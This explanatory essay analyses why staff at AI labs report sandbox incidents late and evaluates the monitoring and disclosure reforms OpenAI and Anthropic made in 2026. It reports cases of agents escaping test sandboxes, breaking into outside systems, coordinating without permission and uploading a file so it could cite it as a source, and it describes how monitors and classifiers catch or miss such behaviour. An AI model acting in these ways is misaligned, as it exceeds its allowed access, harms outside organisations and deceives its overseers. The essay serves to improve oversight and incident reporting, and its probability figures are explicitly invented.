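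Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they rely on people. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* describes criteria for this ranking, adapted from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. Strong remedies are engineering controls, such as an electronic form that only a senior doctor can alter. Medium remedies include standard ways of communicating. Training and education are weak because they work only if people change what they do.

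The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, ranks forcing functions first, automation second and education last. A forcing function is a design that stops people from continuing until they have done something, such as a microwave oven that won't run until its door is closed. Rankings differ on some details. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, for example, puts new policies in the lowest of three tiers, along with training.

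The top of the ranking is well supported, at least for preventing accidents at work. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found that the more effective measures removed a hazard at its source or separated workers from it. It found too little evidence to judge safety campaigns, training or efforts to change a workplace's attitude to safety, so these may still work. The review also studied accidents, not whether people report them. An engineer can put a guard on a saw so that nobody has to be careful, but a lab will always need some people to speak up, because nobody can program a monitor to catch behaviour that nobody has thought of.

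### When the two rules disagree

A researcher who sees a strange web address in a log and doesn't realise that it is an incident lacks knowledge, so the remedy suggested under the Wheel is to teach her. Under the safety ranking, it is to have the sandbox compare every address with the approved list and automatically report any that aren't on it. The automatic check is better here because a computer can do it well, and it doesn't depend on the researcher remembering her training.

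Now suppose she understands the rule but wrote the faulty settings herself and fears for her job. A lab that looked only at the safety ranking might add a forcing function, such as a compulsory question at the end of each test about whether the agent crossed a limit. She could still lie and answer "no", so a promise of protection might do more, even though it is only a policy.

Entirely new agent behaviour is a harder case because no list or monitor covers it yet. The lab depends on someone finding the behaviour odd and knowing that the security team wants to hear about odd things. Education may be the only remedy available here, even though it is the weakest type.

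A lab can combine the two rules by using the Wheel to discard remedies that don't address the cause, then choosing the strongest remaining one it can afford. For the frightened researcher, that is probably the automatic report, with protection for whatever the sandbox can't detect. The sandbox reports every unapproved address no matter who wrote the settings, so neither she nor a colleague has to decide whether to report her.

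The same procedure rules out retraining people in what they already know, a mistake that *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns against.

### An invented example

Suppose that a lab wants staff to report sandbox incidents within a day of seeing them. For this to happen, a researcher must recognise the incident, know where to report it, be willing to, and have the time and a working channel. If these steps are independent, the chance of a timely report is:

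P = recognition × route × willingness × opportunity

All the numbers below are invented.

| | Recognition | Route | Willingness | Opportunity | Chance of a timely report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| After protection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| After both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

No step looks terrible on its own, yet seven out of ten incidents are reported late or not at all. The lab should usually start with the weakest step, which here is recognition. Ten extra points of recognition would raise the chance of a timely report by 5 points, while ten extra points of opportunity would raise it by only 3.4. If the lab perfected the other three steps but not recognition, it would still hear about only 60% of incidents on time. If the weakest step is very hard to change, though, the lab might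 get more for its money by improving another.

Remedies also reinforce each other. Training alone adds 15 points and protection alone adds 11, but together they add 31, because some people who learn to recognise incidents would be afraid to report them without protection.

This makes remedies easy to misjudge. If willingness were only 0.2, the same training would raise the chance of a timely report from about 9% to 13%. The lab might conclude that training doesn't work, when it did work but fear kept most of the benefit from showing up in reports. A similar effect could help explain why courses for doctors improved their knowledge more clearly than their reporting.

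The formula assumes that people who recognise incidents are as willing to report as people who don't, and that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. Motivated ignorance breaks both assumptions. A researcher who is afraid of what she might find may leave an alert unread, so fear can make her less likely to recognise an incident as well as less likely to report one. Protecting her could then improve both steps. If protection also raised the probability of recognition from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance of a timely report would rise to 48% instead of 41%.

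Improving one step can also make another worse. Training may teach people how serious an incident is, and so how much trouble they could be in. If that cut their willingness to report from 0.7 to 0.55, training would raise the chance of a timely report only to 36%, barely better than doing nothing.

### A diagnostic sequence

A lab can estimate these numbers itself with methods described earlier. It should start with the methods that need few resources, because they may make the more demanding ones unnecessary.

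1. Test the rule and the route. Two members of the security team sort the same log excerpts, and somebody sends a test report late on a Saturday. If the two disagree often, or nobody answers the report by Sunday morning, the lab should fix this before it studies its staff.
2. Test what staff know. A random sample of researchers take the log-excerpt test. Wrong choices of excerpt suggest a problem with recognition, and wrong addresses suggest that staff don't know the route.
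3. Put dates on past incidents. For each incident that a monitor or an audit found, the lab compares the first staff message about it with the first report. If nobody noticed, none of the remedies aimed at staff will help. If a report arrived quickly and then sat unread, the trouble is in triage.
4. Ask the people who knew. Someone outside their line of management interviews those who noticed an incident and reported it late, with a promise not to punish them for their answers. Vignettes can help to separate fear from loyalty.
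5. Try one remedy in some teams. The lab chooses the teams at random, compares them with the rest for a few months, and then gives the remedy to everyone if it worked.
6. Repeat the cheap tests, because the weakest step will probably have changed.

Only the trial in step 5 can show what a remedy does, but a lab may not have enough incidents for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of incidents reported on time, the lab would need about 160 incidents in each group. For a rise from 30% to 62%, it would need about 36 in each. The numbers needed should be somewhat higher in practice, because people in the same team tend to behave alike. A lab with few incidents could therefore test training and protection together but not separately, unless it adds harmless fake incidents.

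Labs can adopt some remedies without waiting for any of this. For example, one email is enough to assign someone to read the security channel tonight, and doing so seems very unlikely to make things worse.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced reforms after the incidents of summer 2026.

| Reform | Delays it mainly addresses | What it leaves largely untouched |
|---|---|---|
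| OpenAI's plan of action, August | Late detection, unclear definitions, unclear authority to stop work | Fear, futility, loyalty, and a deadline for telling victims |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework, September | Lack of a route for staff, slow public disclosure of simple cases | Fear, the time before a member of staff flags a case, and complex cases |
| Anthropic's measures, August | Late detection, overloaded or careless triage | Staff's duty to report, their protection, and escalation |

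#### OpenAI's plan of action

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Examples include an agent trying to get past a boundary and agents coordinating without permission. OpenAI also promised an escalation protocol for problems that monitors or employees detect. It said it would specify which teams must join the response and who may pause a test, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties or approve a restart.

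These promises fit the June 27 decision to let the test continue and the fact that leaders didn't know about the message board in early July. If the on-call staff lacked a definition or lacked the authority to stop the test, the plan should give them both.

The plan is strongest on alerts. OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising an alert, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

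Under the new rule, a test would stop unless somebody showed that the alert was false. This reverses the default in June, when the test went on because nobody had decided to stop it. NASA's engineers had the opposite burden when they wanted pictures of Columbia, because they had to show that the danger was real. OpenAI was also building a system to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't answer, which would be a true forcing function. In August that system was unfinished, and OpenAI still described much of the rest of the plan as future work.

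The weak point is the decision that an alert is false. A tired engineer with a release deadline has an incentive to decide that it is, and Anthropic has found its own reviewers dismissing real problems as false positives. OpenAI could reduce this risk by requiring someone outside the team to confirm every dismissal of a severe alert.

The plan does much less for a researcher who notices something that no monitor has caught. The escalation protocol is supposed to cover her, but the 30-minute limits apply only to alerts from monitors. The plan also doesn't mention fear or futility. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January, had already addressed fear on paper. It was in force when employees reportedly felt pressure to keep quiet about the German wiki, and when the October dismissals left some colleagues afraid, according to the people dismissed. If those accounts are right, employees'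 willingness to report may now be a bigger problem at OpenAI than their ability to recognize an incident, and better definitions will achieve less than they should.

There is another reason not to judge the plan by its wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already included a procedure for triaging incidents and reporting them outside the company, but the on-call staff still made their decision in June.

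#### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16 OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment. Under it, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, each case then goes on one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure should become public within six business days.
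- Cases that need a minor investigation should become public within 12.
- Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed time limit.

The limits for simple cases would be a real improvement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. The six cases it published with the framework give an idea of the old pace. OpenAI had discovered the most recent on August 9, 38 days before publication, and at least three of the others on May 25, 114 days before, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

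But the framework can't shorten delays before an employee flags a case. In one of the May 25 discoveries, a model had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same event to October 2025. If it is the same event, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it, and a six-day limit on publication would have made little difference to the total delay.

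The missing time limit for complex cases matters more, because these are the cases most likely to have victims. For them, OpenAI promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have been treated as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare intrusion probably was one too. When OpenAI published the framework, its security team had known about the intrusion for at least five weeks and the company had emailed Services Australia only days earlier, yet the intrusion was not among the six cases. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* infers that OpenAI was handling it as a complex case.

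The slow track is defensible because a public notice can reveal an unfixed hole to attackers, and it takes time to find out what an agent did. Neither reason justifies delaying a private warning to the victim, who usually has to fix the hole. Even the 12-day limit, counted from August 12, would have expired on August 28, almost two weeks before OpenAI's email. OpenAI could keep its slow track for the public and still promise to warn any affected organisation within, say, 72 hours.

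For OpenAI's own staff, the framework mainly supplies a route for reporting cases and an owner responsible for handling them. It may also reduce the sense that reporting is futile, because an employee who flags a case and later reads about it on the company's website knows that somebody listened. But the safety and alignment teams decide which cases to disclose, and if they decline to publish one without explaining why, the employee who flagged it may well be less likely to flag the next.

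#### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic's main problem was late detection. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, it began reviewing test transcripts only on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It disclosed the incidents a week later. Better monitoring was therefore the right first step.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts an agent's actions as they happen. If an agent in a test tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This remedy is near the top of the safety engineers' ranking because it can turn an incident into a near miss and report it without relying on someone having the courage to speak up.

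The incidents happened in a test environment run by another company, so Anthropic also asked outside testers to commit to similar monitoring. The testers' monitors should alert a human and end any run that goes beyond what the test allows. But the published practices don't set a deadline for telling Anthropic, so a tester could follow them and still report a dangerous run weeks after stopping it.

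The post also gives unusually direct evidence of overloaded triage inside an AI lab, although it concerns faulty training tasks rather than safety incidents. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks and environments faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged, and problems arrived faster than staff could handle them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some flawed environments as false positives.

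The freeze was a good remedy for a lack of time, because it stopped new work from arriving while people caught up. Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. To address the careless dismissals, it tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag. This is a weaker remedy, because a hurried reviewer can misapply strict criteria as easily as loose ones.

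In its post, Anthropic doesn't say what its employees must report, how it protects them or who may stop a test after a human has received an alert. It may cover this in other documents, and California law already requires it to have an anonymous channel for serious concerns. Still, if an agent does something the classifier wasn't built to recognise, Anthropic will depend on an employee to notice and report it.

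#### Meta and Google

The Indian Express reports that Meta, like Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, disclosed incidents months after they happened, but it isn't clear whether Meta needs better monitoring or faster reporting. The evaluation of 2025 safety frameworks described earlier suggests that an obvious first step for both Meta and Google DeepMind is to publicly name an executive responsible for risk. That would make someone responsible for reports but do little for employees who are afraid to make them.

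### Have the reforms worked?

The companies' early evidence is more about detection than reporting. OpenAI claims its new monitors would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face break-in, but this is a reconstruction after the event. It doesn't show how often the monitors raise false alarms, or whether the people they page would stop a test that colleagues want to finish.

Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found no agents that had broken out to reach outside resources without authorization, but it did find some that had made use of various faulty settings. This was useful because the company found the faults itself before they led to harm outside. However, Anthropic both ran the search and reported the results, and a monitor that would miss a new behaviour in a live test can also miss it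 in old transcripts.

Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's post gives the time staff took to report incidents before the reforms, so outsiders have no baseline for judging any improvement. OpenAI could supply one fairly easily, because its misalignment reports already explain how it discovered each case. If they also gave the dates when the event happened, when an employee first noticed it and when the responsible team heard about it, readers could calculate the detection and reporting gaps.
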